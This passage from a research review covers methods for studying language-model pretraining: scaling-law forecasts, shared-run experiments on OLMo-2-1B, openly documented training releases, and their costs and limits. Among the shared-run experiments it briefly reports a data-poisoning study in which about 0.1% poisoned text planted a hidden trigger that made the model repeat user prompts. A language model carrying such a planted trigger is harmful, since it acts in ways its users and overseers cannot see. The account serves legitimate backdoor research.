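A forecast predicts the loss of the whole recipe, so it can't isolate the effect of any one change. The 535-billion-parameter model combines short convolutions (which mix neighboring tokens much as Canon layers do), several unusual normalization steps, a new way to balance work between experts, and a variant of the Muon optimizer. Even if its loss matched the forecast exactly, the team would know only that these parts together scaled as expected, because a recipe with a useless or mildly harmful component can be just as predictable.

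The team could measure what the short convolutions contribute by training a second ladder without them and comparing the two forecasts. But only the chosen recipe would get a full-scale run, so the other forecast would remain untested.

The final recipe also reflects the team's circumstances, so it doesn't rank designs by merit. Dial explains that the team had a fixed set of chips and a December deadline. The team had evidence that Marin's earlier models trained stably, so a design that departed from them needed a larger advantage to be worth the risk. Speed on the available hardware mattered more than how much a design learned from each token. Another team with different chips and more time might reasonably have chosen differently.

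The same limit applies to the data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin sorted its text into 200 groups by topic and quality, then trained just over 1,000 small models on different proportions of each group. The team used a regression on the results to estimate which proportions would give the best benchmark performance. Because the team chose the proportions, it avoided the confounding that affects regressions on released models. But 1,000 runs is only about five per group, so the regression has to be based on a fairly simple relationship between the proportions and the score. The best mix for small models may also not be the best for a model with 535 billion parameters, and finding out would take at least one more run at that size.

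A correct loss forecast is also weak evidence of how well the model will do at any particular task. Loss depends partly on which text the researchers measure it on. Snowball trained on more code than the 129-billion-parameter model, and code is easier to predict, so Dial warns against comparing the two training losses directly. Snowball's loss came within 1% of the forecast, yet Feuer puts the post-trained model nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. These results don't conflict, because the team had forecast the model's loss and not its rank among other models. Post-training also added data and settings that the forecast didn't cover.

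Marin tries to forecast benchmark scores for Delphi in two steps. Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOPs score near chance on benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, but the probability they assign to correct answers improves smoothly with scale. The team therefore fits a scaling law to that probability, then converts it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to models from outside the suite. This second step is observational, and if the outside models had been trained more on the test format than Delphi had, the conversion might be wrong for Delphi even if the first step were perfect. The 0.2% error applies to loss, not to these benchmark forecasts. König and colleagues report that other researchers have had mixed success forecasting benchmark scores.

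### Comparing two procedures by their curves

Many methods help more at one scale than another, so researchers who compare them at a single scale can pick the wrong method. In a made-up example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory that tested only at the smaller scale might not think the design was worth adopting.

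Researchers can instead train a ladder for each procedure and compare the curves. In the example below, procedure A follows the earlier invented curve, with a floor of 1.50. Procedure B has the same floor and starts with a higher loss, but its loss falls slightly faster (γ is 0.11 instead of 0.10). The last column shows the compute A would need to match B's loss, as a multiple of the compute B used.

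| Compute, in FLOPs | Loss with A | Loss with B | Compute A needs relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.50 | 3.60 | 0.61 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.76 | 2.77 | 0.97 |
| 10²¹ | 2.50 | 2.48 | 1.22 |
| 10²³ | 2.13 | 2.09 | 1.94 |

B looks worse in every run up to 10²⁰ FLOPs but is nearly twice as efficient at 10²³. The ratio between the parts of the loss above the floor is

(k_B / k_A) × C^(γ_A − γ_B)

If both procedures have the same γ, this ratio is constant and B saves the same share of compute at every scale. If γ differs, the effect of B depends on scale, so researchers have to state which scale they mean.

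Comparing curves takes more evidence than comparing results at one size. B's advantage in the example depends on a difference of 0.01 between two fitted exponents, and a badly tuned or unlucky run at one end of a ladder could create or hide that difference. The two procedures may also have different floors. When Lourie and colleagues allowed for different floors in their comparison of pre-norm and post-norm, the predicted winner at very large scales changed.

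A curve over compute alone also assumes some balance between parameters and data. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale (Part II)*, fit a surface that gives the loss for any combination of the two, and report that it fits much better than Chinchilla's formula. Such a surface helps a developer who plans to train a small model for an unusually long time. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) applies the same approach to comparing test sets, tracking how the ratio between the errors on two sets changes with compute across 255 models trained on three datasets. Some gaps between subjects or kinds of text narrow as models grow and others don't, so a procedure's curve for average loss can differ from its curve for a particular kind of text.

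Marin's speedup figures show how a curve for one recipe can be used to measure the efficiency of another. Hall reports that the 129-billion-parameter run was 6.7 times as efficient as the dense Delphi recipe in theory and 3.6 times as efficient in practice on Google's TPU v4 chips. The practical gain would probably differ on other hardware, and both figures are for the new recipe as a whole.

Comparisons with other developers' models are harder to interpret. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding company Magic, fits a curve to Magic's own models and compares it with two models from DeepSeek and one each from Moonshot and Nvidia. By this measure, Magic's recipe is 48 times as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro's on private code, 45 times on research papers and 127 times on mathematical reasoning. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the three figures are 47, 35 and 15. Switching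 from code to mathematics nearly triples Magic's lead over DeepSeek and cuts its lead over Nvidia by two-thirds.

The recipes differ in data, architecture and settings, and one or two models from each competitor aren't enough to show how that competitor's recipe scales. A developer may also train a smaller model past the compute-optimal point to make it cheaper to run, which makes its recipe look inefficient on a chart of training compute. Magic's recipe may well be much more efficient, since its advantage is large and appears in all three kinds of text. But the comparison can't show whether the advantage comes from a better learning method or from training data that more closely resembles the test text.

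### Ten experiments in one training run

Small models don't help a researcher who wants to study a larger one directly. However, several researchers can share one training run if each of their questions concerns a small part of the training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested this by retraining OLMo-2-1B (1.5 billion parameters) on 210 billion tokens, with ten experiments built into the data.

| Experiment | Tokens changed | Purpose | Repeats earlier work? |
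|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | 26 million | find how often a model must see a fact to learn it | no |
| Mathematical reasoning | 180 million | measure the benefit of a few synthetic problems | no |
| Benchmark contamination | 106 million | measure how much leaked test answers raise scores | yes |
| Memorization patterns | 246 million | find which kinds of secret text leak most | yes |
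| Verbatim memorization | 1.1 billion | see if a model can complete texts it never saw word for word | yes |
| Watermarks | 210 million | detect which text a model trained on | no |
| Poisoning | 235 million | plant a hidden trigger | yes |
| Forgetting curves | 19 million | measure how fast a model forgets a batch | yes |
| News articles | 152 million | prepare material for research on unlearning | no |
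| Replacement text | 1.5 billion | test collaboration with another group | no |

The run took 15 days on eight H100 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours. Ten separate runs would have taken ten times as long. Bordt and Pawelczyk also didn't need to train an untreated model, because they used the original OLMo-2-1B as the baseline. Both models started from the same weights and trained on the same batches of text, apart from the experimental changes. The original was set to train for much longer, so the researchers took its checkpoint after 90,000 steps and lowered the learning rate to zero over the next 10,000, as they did for their own model. The final validation loss was 2.6088 for the original and 2.6100 for the model with the experiments.

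In the knowledge experiment, the researchers added texts about invented subjects, such as a government on Mars. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often they would appear next. By the end, this probability was 0.05, below the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of the related questions correctly. Because the program adjusted the repetitions to this model's progress, the experiment shows how to reach a level of knowledge but doesn't directly measure the effect of a fixed number of repetitions.

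For mathematics, the researchers replaced 0.09% of the training data with synthetic word problems. The model became much better at these problems and slightly better at ones that needed more steps than any in its training data. They repeated all the experiments with three other model sizes, and the reasoning skill appeared only in models with at least 546 million parameters. Small proxy models can miss effects like this. The researchers would have seen no benefit if they had used only their smallest model, which had 179 million parameters.

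In the watermark experiment, the researchers added random noise to the model's internal representation of selected text. They could later detect the noise in how the model responded to that text, more easily when the text came from late in training.

Besides the contamination result described earlier, the repeated experiments confirmed that:

- secrets made of rare tokens were easier to memorize than secrets made of random or model-generated ones;
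- the model completed 74.4% of a set of sequences word for word, although the researchers had kept those exact sequences out of its training data;
- after training on about 0.1% poisoned data, the model repeated a user's prompt when it contained a trigger phrase;
- the loss on a batch reached its lowest point about 25 steps after the model trained on it, then slowly rose as the model forgot.

Bordt and Pawelczyk report no results for the last two experiments in the table. Another research group designed the replacement-text experiment without knowing the details of the other experiments, as a first test of whether separate groups could share a run.

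### Testing for interference

All ten experiments change the same weights, so one might alter another's result. To measure an experiment's effect in a shared run, researchers have to assume that its outcome would be the same without the others. If Y_i is the outcome of experiment i and T is any set of other experiments, this means

Y_i with i alone = Y_i with i and T

where the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution over chance variation. Checking every combination of ten experiments would take 1,024 full training runs.

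Bordt and Pawelczyk use a test that needs less compute. They train a saved checkpoint for another 100 steps, with about 1% of the text taken from one experiment, and then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeat this for each experiment and finish with a run that includes them all. If training on experiment A's text changes experiment B's outcome, the two shouldn't share a run.

To check that the test could detect interference, they tried it on benchmarks, which often contain similar questions. Training on the answers to ARC Easy raised the score on ARC Challenge by 6.2 points, so a researcher who contaminated both benchmarks in one run would overestimate the effect of each. They found no significant interference between the experiments in their own run. The result was similar with a later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

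This is good evidence against large and immediate effects. But 100 extra steps are a proxy for 100,000 steps of pretraining, so the test has the construct validity problem that König and colleagues describe. Interference that builds up slowly might not appear. In the larger models, scores on the reasoning problems also varied by about 1 point for unrelated reasons, so a smaller effect would be hard to see. The test couldn't be used for the verbatim memorization experiment, which depends on the absence of certain texts throughout training, because the checkpoint had already been trained on them.

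The five successful replications provide a second check, since the original studies didn't share a run with these other experiments. The replications would probably have exposed serious interference, but modest interference could change an effect's size without reversing the finding. For example, contamination raised scores less than in the earlier study, but the model and training length also differed, so the comparison can't show whether the other nine experiments contributed. Bordt and Pawelczyk are careful about this risk, and in the paper they wrote with König and colleagues, they treat interference as the main threat to single-run designs.

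### Questions a shared run can't answer

A single run has one architecture, one tokenizer and one optimizer, so researchers can't use it to compare different choices of these. They also can't test a large change to the data, such as doubling the share of code, because it could alter the model's general behavior and so affect the other experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend combining experiments in one run when the outcomes respond strongly to small changes in the text, and advise caution when two experiments target similar behavior. The method is therefore poorly suited to testing whether mathematics improves reasoning in general, even though the effect of synthetic problems on performance on similar problems was easy to measure.

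A shared run also has only one set of initial weights and one data order, so it doesn't show how much an effect would vary between training runs. An average over many documents can hide differences between them. If a model memorizes 10% of a set of secrets, the risk for a particular secret may be higher or lower, depending on how unusual its text is and when it appeared in training.

Nobody yet knows how many experiments can share a run. These ten experiments changed 1.8% of the tokens and had little effect on the model as a whole. When the researchers raised the share of reasoning problems to 5% in a short test, validation loss rose slightly. The limit probably depends on what the experiments change as well as how many tokens they use, so each new combination needs its own test for interference.

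## Fully documented training pipelines and what limits them

Bordt and Pawelczyk could fit ten experiments into one training run because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had published OLMo-2-1B's code, settings, checkpoints and training text, in the order the model processed it. Most developers publish much less. Outsiders can run only the experiments that a release's contents allow, and only if they can pay for the computing.

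### What a release has to contain

To learn what effect one data filter had on a model, a researcher compares the original recipe with a copy that leaves out the filter and keeps everything else the same.

| Item in the release | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Training text, in the order used | repeat the original run as a control |
| Unfiltered text, with the filtering and mixing code | change one filter and keep the others |
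| Tokenizer | cut new text into tokens the same way |
| All settings, including changes made during the run | avoid changing a second variable by accident |
| Random seeds | give the treated run and the control the same starting weights |
| Software versions and hardware layout | track down small numerical differences |
| Checkpoints with the optimizer's state | start an experiment partway through training |
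| Training logs | compare a rerun with the original step by step |
| Failed and discarded runs | count the attempts behind the published result |

A researcher who has only the finished corpus can make a filter stricter but can't loosen it, because the documents it removed are missing. To test another tokenizer, researchers need the text itself, not just the token IDs.

Having the code is no substitute for having the data either. While preparing the last training phase of a 32-billion-parameter model, Marin's team found that a mathematics dataset included test questions from GSM8K. They had already changed their code to drop the file, but according to Marin, the cluster was still using a copy saved before the fix. Anyone who ran the corrected code would have built a different corpus from the one used to train the model.

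Checkpoints are most useful when they include the optimizer's state. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight and uses them to set the size of the next update. A run restarted without these averages takes different steps from the original, at least for a while. With them, a researcher can continue training twice from one checkpoint and apply a treatment to only one of the runs, without repeating the earlier training.

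Failed runs matter because some changes appear to work by chance. If a team tests 20 useless changes with a 5% false-alarm rate, on average one will look effective. Readers who see only that result can't tell how much to discount it.

### Releases from Pythia to Olmicro

EleutherAI set the pattern for fully documented training in 2023 with Pythia, a suite of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The group trained eight model sizes on its corpus, the Pile, and the same eight on a deduplicated version. Within each set, every model trained on about 300 billion tokens in the same order. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints per model and the tools to reconstruct each training batch.

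Later that year, the LLM360 project released Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model. The project divided Amber's training text into 360 chunks and saved a checkpoint after each, so researchers could match a change in the model to the text it had just been trained on. In 2024, Ai2 released the first OLMo models, along with their training corpus, Dolma, and the software that built it. Outsiders could therefore change Dolma's filters as well as study the finished corpus.

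These releases mainly documented pretraining. With *Olmo 3* in 2025, Ai2 set out to publish the whole "model flow", which it defines as every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency needed to create or modify a model. That includes mid-training and post-training, where developers often make the changes that affect benchmark scores most.

Two more releases came out in late 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on November 30, presents five base models as a modern successor to Pythia. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU and can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, while all five Olmicro models can handle about 64,000. On December 2, the European consortium OpenEuroLLM announced its first official model in *Prelude 9B*. The model has 9 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages.

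| Release | Parameters | Training text | Checkpoints | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70 million to 12 billion | in training order | 154 per model | none |
| LLM360's Amber (2023) | 7 billion | in training order, in 360 chunks | 360 | chat versions |
| OLMo (2024) | 1 and 7 billion | corpus and the software that built it | every 1,000 steps | instruction-tuned version |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | all stages | from all stages | models, data and code |
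| Olmicro (2026) | 275 million to 2.7 billion | all three stages | 1,707 in total | results only |
| Prelude (2026) | 9 billion | main phase; final phase promised | throughout training | promised |

According to *Olmicro* (2026), a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, the 1,707 checkpoints come with training states, including optimizer states. The summary also points out that the list of released files includes no post-trained models or post-training code, although Ai2 reports that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning brought the largest Olmicro model to 77.3% on MATH500. Outsiders can repeat the pretraining behind that score but would have to reconstruct the post-training from the technical report.

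Prelude's published training data is incomplete. The consortium is still preparing to release the roughly 2 trillion tokens used in the last 20% of training, when the learning rate fell. Until then, nobody can reconstruct the whole run from the published data, as GeekRadar notes in *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). The missing fifth may matter more than its size suggests, since developers often save their best text for the end. Researchers can already test the effect of the data mix in this phase by training copies of the checkpoint from just before it on two mixes of their own.

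Researchers might not be able to continue training from Prelude's checkpoints exactly as the OpenEuroLLM consortium did. A model card the consortium published while Prelude was still training lists weights, configuration, tokenizer and sample outputs in each checkpoint, but no optimizer state.

### Why a shared recipe can still vary two things

The Olmicro models share an architecture and a three-stage recipe. Four-fifths of their layers are Gated DeltaNet, the linear design that Allen-Zhu tested in modified form, and the rest use full attention. But the amount of pretraining text rises from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest.

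A line fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points, which is evidence that the recipe scales predictably. The fit doesn't isolate the effect of adding parameters, because the largest model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest and was also trained on twelve times as much text.

Pythia is better suited to that question because its models were all trained on the same amount of data. Researchers could match the Olmicro models' token counts by comparing the finished small model with the largest one's checkpoint at 423 billion tokens, but the two would be at different points in their training schedules. Olmicro's smallest model, however, already answers multiple-choice questions well above chance, so researchers can study how that skill develops in a model small enough to retrain. Ai2 is also releasing shorter architecture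 experiments, which let researchers compare design choices under matched conditions.

### Marin's open development

The Marin project works in public from the start, whereas developers usually release their materials after the work is finished and choose what to include. For each experiment, the Marin team opens a page on GitHub, writes the experiment as code, streams the logs during the run, and discusses the outcome on the same page. Before its largest runs, the team also publishes a forecast of the loss.

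This makes failures hard to leave out. When the loss of the 32-billion-parameter model began to spike, people following the run could see it. Some told the team the model was doomed, and others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team later published an account of the whole run, including the attempts it abandoned.

Benjamin Recht, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that his field progresses quickly because researchers share data and code and compete on common tests. Marin also shares the decisions made during development. Outsiders can learn from a finished recipe which learning rate the developers used, but from a public discussion they can also learn that the developers tried four others or chose it because a deadline was near.

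The same practice now covers post-training. Feuer describes the released version of Snowball, Marin's 67-billion-parameter model, as the final model in a graph with 14 models and 15 connections. The connections represent four techniques: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with checked answers, a form of preference training, and merging the weights of several models. Most of the checkpoints got worse on at least some benchmarks. A researcher who compared only the base model with the final one would miss these declines, and might credit one technique with a gain that came from another.

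### A full record of a run that kept changing

Marin trained its 32-billion-parameter model on about 6.4 trillion tokens in 2025. The team planned to scale up a recipe that had worked for an 8-billion-parameter model, but then changed it repeatedly.

| Step | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18,500 | batch reduced from 8,192 text sequences to 7,680 | the team had lost one of four groups of chips, and the batch had to divide by three |
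| 21,010 | batch restored to 8,192 | the run moved to another type of chip |
| 56,400 | tighter limit on the size of gradients | loss spikes |
| 72,200 | added limit on the size of weight updates | the spikes continued |
| about 74,000 to 80,000 | that limit switched off | a mistake |
| 80,000 | normalization added to the attention layers | training had become unstable |
| 160,000 | new data mix and falling learning rate | final phase |
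| about 174,000 | educational Python code added | revision of the data mix |

The model had one architecture for the first 42% of its training tokens and another for the rest, but a spreadsheet of released models, like those used in observational studies, would list only one.

The change at step 80,000 comes closest to an experiment. The team tried three ways of continuing from that checkpoint. In one, they rebuilt the optimizer's state and kept the architecture. In another, they replaced AdamW with Muon. Both runs became unstable again within a few thousand steps. In the third, they normalized the queries and keys in the attention layers, and the spikes disappeared. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens.

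The two failed attempts make it unlikely that a restart alone would have fixed the problem. But the successful continuation both changed the normalization and raised the learning rate gradually again. The team also says it hadn't tuned Muon properly. Marin notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without this normalization, so better settings might have prevented the spikes. The new arrangement rescued this run, but it is unclear whether every model of this size needs it.

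### Two endings from one checkpoint

The team also ran the final phase of training twice, each time for 32,000 steps from the checkpoint at step 160,000, with the same optimizer schedule. It named the runs Bison and Mantis.

Bison scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K when the team used the standard prompt in EleutherAI's test software. Contamination usually raises scores, but the file of leaked test questions lowered this one because its copies left out the annotations that mark each calculation in the standard version. The model had learned the questions without these annotations, so it assigned the standard version a low probability and did worse on it. Its score looked much more reasonable with the other format.

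Bison also exposed a fault in the order of the data. To shuffle N items without storing a long list, Marin's software had used the formula

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N

Here x is the position in training and p(x) is the item used at that position. "Mod N" means the remainder after division by N, and a and N must have no common factor other than 1, so that every item appears exactly once. For example, if N is 1,000, a is 7 and b is 0, the model trains on items 0, 7, 14 and so on up to 994, then on items 1, 8, 15 and so on. If the first 300 items come from one website, the model trains on 43 of them in a row.

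Near step 190,000, Bison's training loss shifted to a new level while its validation loss stayed steady, which suggested that the training text had changed, not the model. Anyone with a, b and N could have reproduced Bison's faulty order exactly. For Mantis, the team switched to a method that shuffles the items much more thoroughly.

| Test | Bison | Mantis |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.7% | 69.1% |
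| MATH | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3% | 42.7% |
| Average of 19 benchmarks | 63.0% | 65.2% |

Both attempts share all of their pretraining, so nothing before step 160,000 can explain these differences. But Mantis had a better shuffle, different mathematics text and, from about step 174,000, extra Python code. The code may explain much of the gain on HumanEval, and removing the leaked questions may have affected the GSM8K score as much as the new mathematics text did. Separating these effects would take further runs from the same checkpoint, each with only one of the changes, and Marin has published enough for others to attempt them.

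### The 535-billion-parameter run

The data mix and sequence length also changed during Marin's largest run, and Dial notes a switch in how the chips exchanged tokens between experts. Each step processed 46.1 million tokens throughout.

The engineers had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and a December deadline. Each week, they asked whether they would get a better model by starting training immediately or by spending another week speeding up the software, taking into account how much they could speed it up after training began. This was a sensible way to build a model on a deadline, but an experimenter would have kept the training recipe fixed.

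The team could have tested a change of data mix by also continuing from the same checkpoint with the old mix for a while. Dial gives the planned training time as about 80 days, so a comparison lasting 5% of the run would have occupied all 768 chips for four days. With a December deadline and 15 days in reserve, that would have been a lot of time to give up.

### How few releases qualify

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. In the introduction, Mozilla also praises a Swiss consortium for publishing a national model's weights, data and training code, so the 16 releases are better evidence about the best-known models than about every model.

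The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but it doesn't always require the data itself. Such a system is fine for someone who wants to use or adapt it. An experimenter needs more, because a small difference between two corpora could obscure the effect of a single data filter.

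Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse founded the European Open Source AI Index, which scores each part of a release separately. In 2024, they surveyed more than 45 generative AI systems and found that many of those called open source had open weights at best, and that developers most often withheld information about training data.

Nvidia's Nemotron models show why scoring the parts separately helps. Marin classes Nemotron Nano as open-weight, not open source, but credits Nvidia with releasing significant details of its data and training process. Outsiders can't rebuild the whole model from these, but they have reused Nvidia's web corpus, Nemotron-CC. It made up 97% of the pretraining mix for Marin's 32-billion-parameter model and supplied the text for Allen-Zhu's 64 runs.

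### Cost and storage

The most common objection to publishing a full training pipeline is that hardly anyone can afford to use it. Reported hardware and training times give a rough idea of the range of costs.

| Job | Hardware and time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Olmicro 275M | 8 chips for about a day | 190 |
| Pretraining Olmicro 2.7B | 128 chips for about a week | 21,500 |
| Extending reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 224 chips for 21 days | 113,000 |
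| Pretraining Marin 535B | 768 chips for about 80 days (planned) | 1.5 million |

The chips differ, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. At an assumed price of $5 an hour, pretraining the smallest Olmicro model would cost about $1,000. Detecting an effect as large as the chance variation between runs takes 16 runs with the treatment and 16 without, which would cost about $31,000 at this size. The same experiment with the largest Olmicro model would cost about $3.4 million.

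Outsiders can study larger models without repeating the whole training run. They can start from a late checkpoint, or look up which data the model was trained on and when. This takes only a small fraction of the original compute, but it can't test a choice that affected training from the first step, such as the tokenizer.

Storing the record also costs money. Prelude's weights take up about 18 gigabytes, and the training software saved them every 2,400 steps. Keeping all of the roughly 500 checkpoints would take 9 terabytes, and keeping AdamW's two running averages with them in single precision would add another 36 terabytes. In August 2026, Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling its storage, to nearly two petabytes (2,000 terabytes). A university group that wanted to publish this much would need a similar sponsor.

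### Copyright and text that disappears

Even a developer that wants to publish its training text may not have the right to. The Pile included Books3, a collection of pirated books. In 2023, the site hosting it took the books down after a Danish anti-piracy group complained. Other copies of the Pile survive, but a complete release can later become incomplete.

Marin publishes instructions for building its training corpus instead of copies of the text. Held describes a catalog of 152 sources, most of them pinned to a particular version, containing 25 trillion tokens. Marin's code downloads each source from its original publisher, removes duplicates, and deletes documents that share a run of 13 words with a benchmark. If a publisher withdraws some text, versions of the corpus built later will not include it.

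Held acknowledges that this makes exact repetition impossible. The programming dataset Stack v3, for example, regularly removes code whose authors have opted out, so two teams that follow the instructions a few months apart may get slightly different data. This small loss probably matters little when measuring the average effect of adding code, but it could include the very text needed to study how often a model repeats a particular author's code. Marin could publish a digital fingerprint of each document so that later teams could measure how much is missing, without Marin having to republish the text.

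Another answer is to train only on text that anyone may share. In 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. The two 7-billion-parameter models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 at that size. A legally shareable corpus can therefore produce a useful model, though not one close to the best.

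Restricting a corpus to openly licensed text may also lower model performance. In the open-sci-ref comparison, Comma-0.1, the training set made from the Common Pile, came eighth of nine corpora. But MixtureVitae, which is also mostly free to share, came fourth, so the license alone doesn't determine the result. An openly licensed corpus also has its own mix of subjects and styles, so an effect measured on it might not hold for ordinary web text.

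Post-training data is scarcer still. Feuer writes that there is very little good public data for reinforcement learning, and that some newer laboratories buy private datasets from brokers. A laboratory that buys data this way may be unable to publish it.

### Distance from the strongest models

Fully open models also perform worse than the leading models, and what researchers learn from them may not apply to stronger ones. Marin tested several base models of about 30 billion parameters with the same software. Its own model averaged 65.2%, Ai2's OLMo 2 32B 63.2%, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 32B 68.1%. Snowball also trailed the best open-weight models of its size after post-training.

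How much the weaker capabilities of fully documented models matter depends on the research question. A researcher studying how models learn to answer multiple-choice questions needs a model that can answer them, which rules out Pythia but not Olmicro. A researcher who wants to know why a frontier model behaves badly during a task lasting several hours can't find out from a model that fails in the first few minutes. For such questions, a full record of a weaker model may be less useful than limited access to a stronger one.

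Openness is not the only reason fully documented models lag. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Think 32B on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen3 32B, and says the model narrowed the gap with Qwen3. Olmicro 2.7B roughly matches SmolLM3 3B with less than half the training tokens. More money might therefore close part of the gap, but restrictions on which data a project can publish would remain.

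### Misuse and commercial secrecy

A fully open model has the same risks as any downloadable model. Nobody can recall it, and its users can remove whatever safety training it had. Prelude has had no safety training so far, and OpenEuroLLM warns against using it as a chatbot without further work. Publishing the pipeline adds another risk, because someone with enough computing power could put dangerous text back into the corpus and retrain the model. A published list of removed documents might help them find that text.

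For a model of a few billion parameters, this extra risk is probably small. Anyone who can afford to pretrain a model can also afford to collect text, and fine-tuning the released weights is far cheaper than pretraining. Openness also helps safety research. O'Brien and colleagues could show the effect of removing text on a dangerous biology topic only because they controlled the entire corpus. The risk could outweigh the benefits for a model near the frontier, where a complete recipe might save a hostile group years of work. Developers could then publish the general recipe and withhold the text their filters removed, but outsiders could not test those filters.

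Companies keep their training data secret because competitors could copy it and because publishing it might expose them to lawsuits. They could still run controlled experiments on the data and report the effects. For example, a company could say that removing a source lowered a score by 2 points, and give the number of runs and the settings, without identifying any document. Outsiders would have to trust the report, but they would learn more from it than from a benchmark table.

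Nvidia publishes a good deal, perhaps because it earns most of its money from chips and benefits when more people train models. A company that sells access to its model has less to gain from doing so.

### Funding

The most complete releases come from a few organizations that depend on grants, donated computing or both. Ai2 received $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia to build fully open models for science (Ai2, 2025). OpenEuroLLM receives European Union funding, and in December 2025 it announced a grant of more than 10 million hours of computing on four European supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). Three months later, its leader, Jan Hajič of Charles University, still called finding enough computing for the final models a significant challenge (OpenEuroLLM, 2026).

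Departures from Ai2 add to the uncertainty over money. Ali Farhadi, its chief executive since 2023, stepped down. According to GeekWire, Bill Hilf said that Ai2 would continue to work on Olmo, and also stressed applied work on climate, conservation and health. Nathan Lambert, who had worked on post-training for Olmo, left as well. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he writes that it was clear after Olmo 3 that "some changes were coming", and that he never got another big post-training project started.

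Olmo's future was in dispute by June 2026. In July, Ai2 defended full openness by citing research that had depended on it, including a study of how Olmo 3 reasons about drug names. In October, Ai2 released new software for training large mixture-of-experts models. When it introduced Olmicro on November 30, it wrote that its commitment to making AI research broadly accessible "remains unchanged".

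These releases are better evidence than the statements, and they show that Ai2 is still publishing complete training records. But a commitment to accessible research doesn't require Ai2 to keep training large Olmo models. The largest Olmicro model has less than a tenth of the parameters of Olmo 3 32B, so it isn't a replacement. If no successor appears, researchers will still be able to use Olmo 3, but they will be studying an increasingly dated kind of model, as happened with Pythia.

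### What outsiders have actually retrained

Researchers often call a release reproducible to mean that it contains everything a second team would need to repeat the training, but far fewer releases have been tested by trying to repeat it.

The clearest success is Bordt and Pawelczyk's rerun of OLMo-2-1B, which nearly matched the original's score but covered only the early part of the original run and left out mid-training and post-training. PolyPythias repeated Pythia's pretraining in full, but only for models up to 410 million parameters, while Pythia's largest model has 12 billion. Members of EleutherAI also worked on PolyPythias and could resolve problems that might have stopped outside researchers.

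No outside team is known to have retrained Olmo 3 or Marin's 32-billion-parameter model from beginning to end. Both models may well be reproducible, but the evidence for this is how complete their records are. Problems like Marin's outdated copy of a dataset are easy to miss until someone tries to rebuild the model from the published files.

Olmicro makes such a test much easier. An outside group could pretrain the smallest model unchanged in about a day on one eight-chip machine and compare the loss with Ai2's log at every step. If the curves matched, the group could then change one variable and use the first run as a trusted control. If they didn't, the first step where they diverged would help the group identify what the release had left out.
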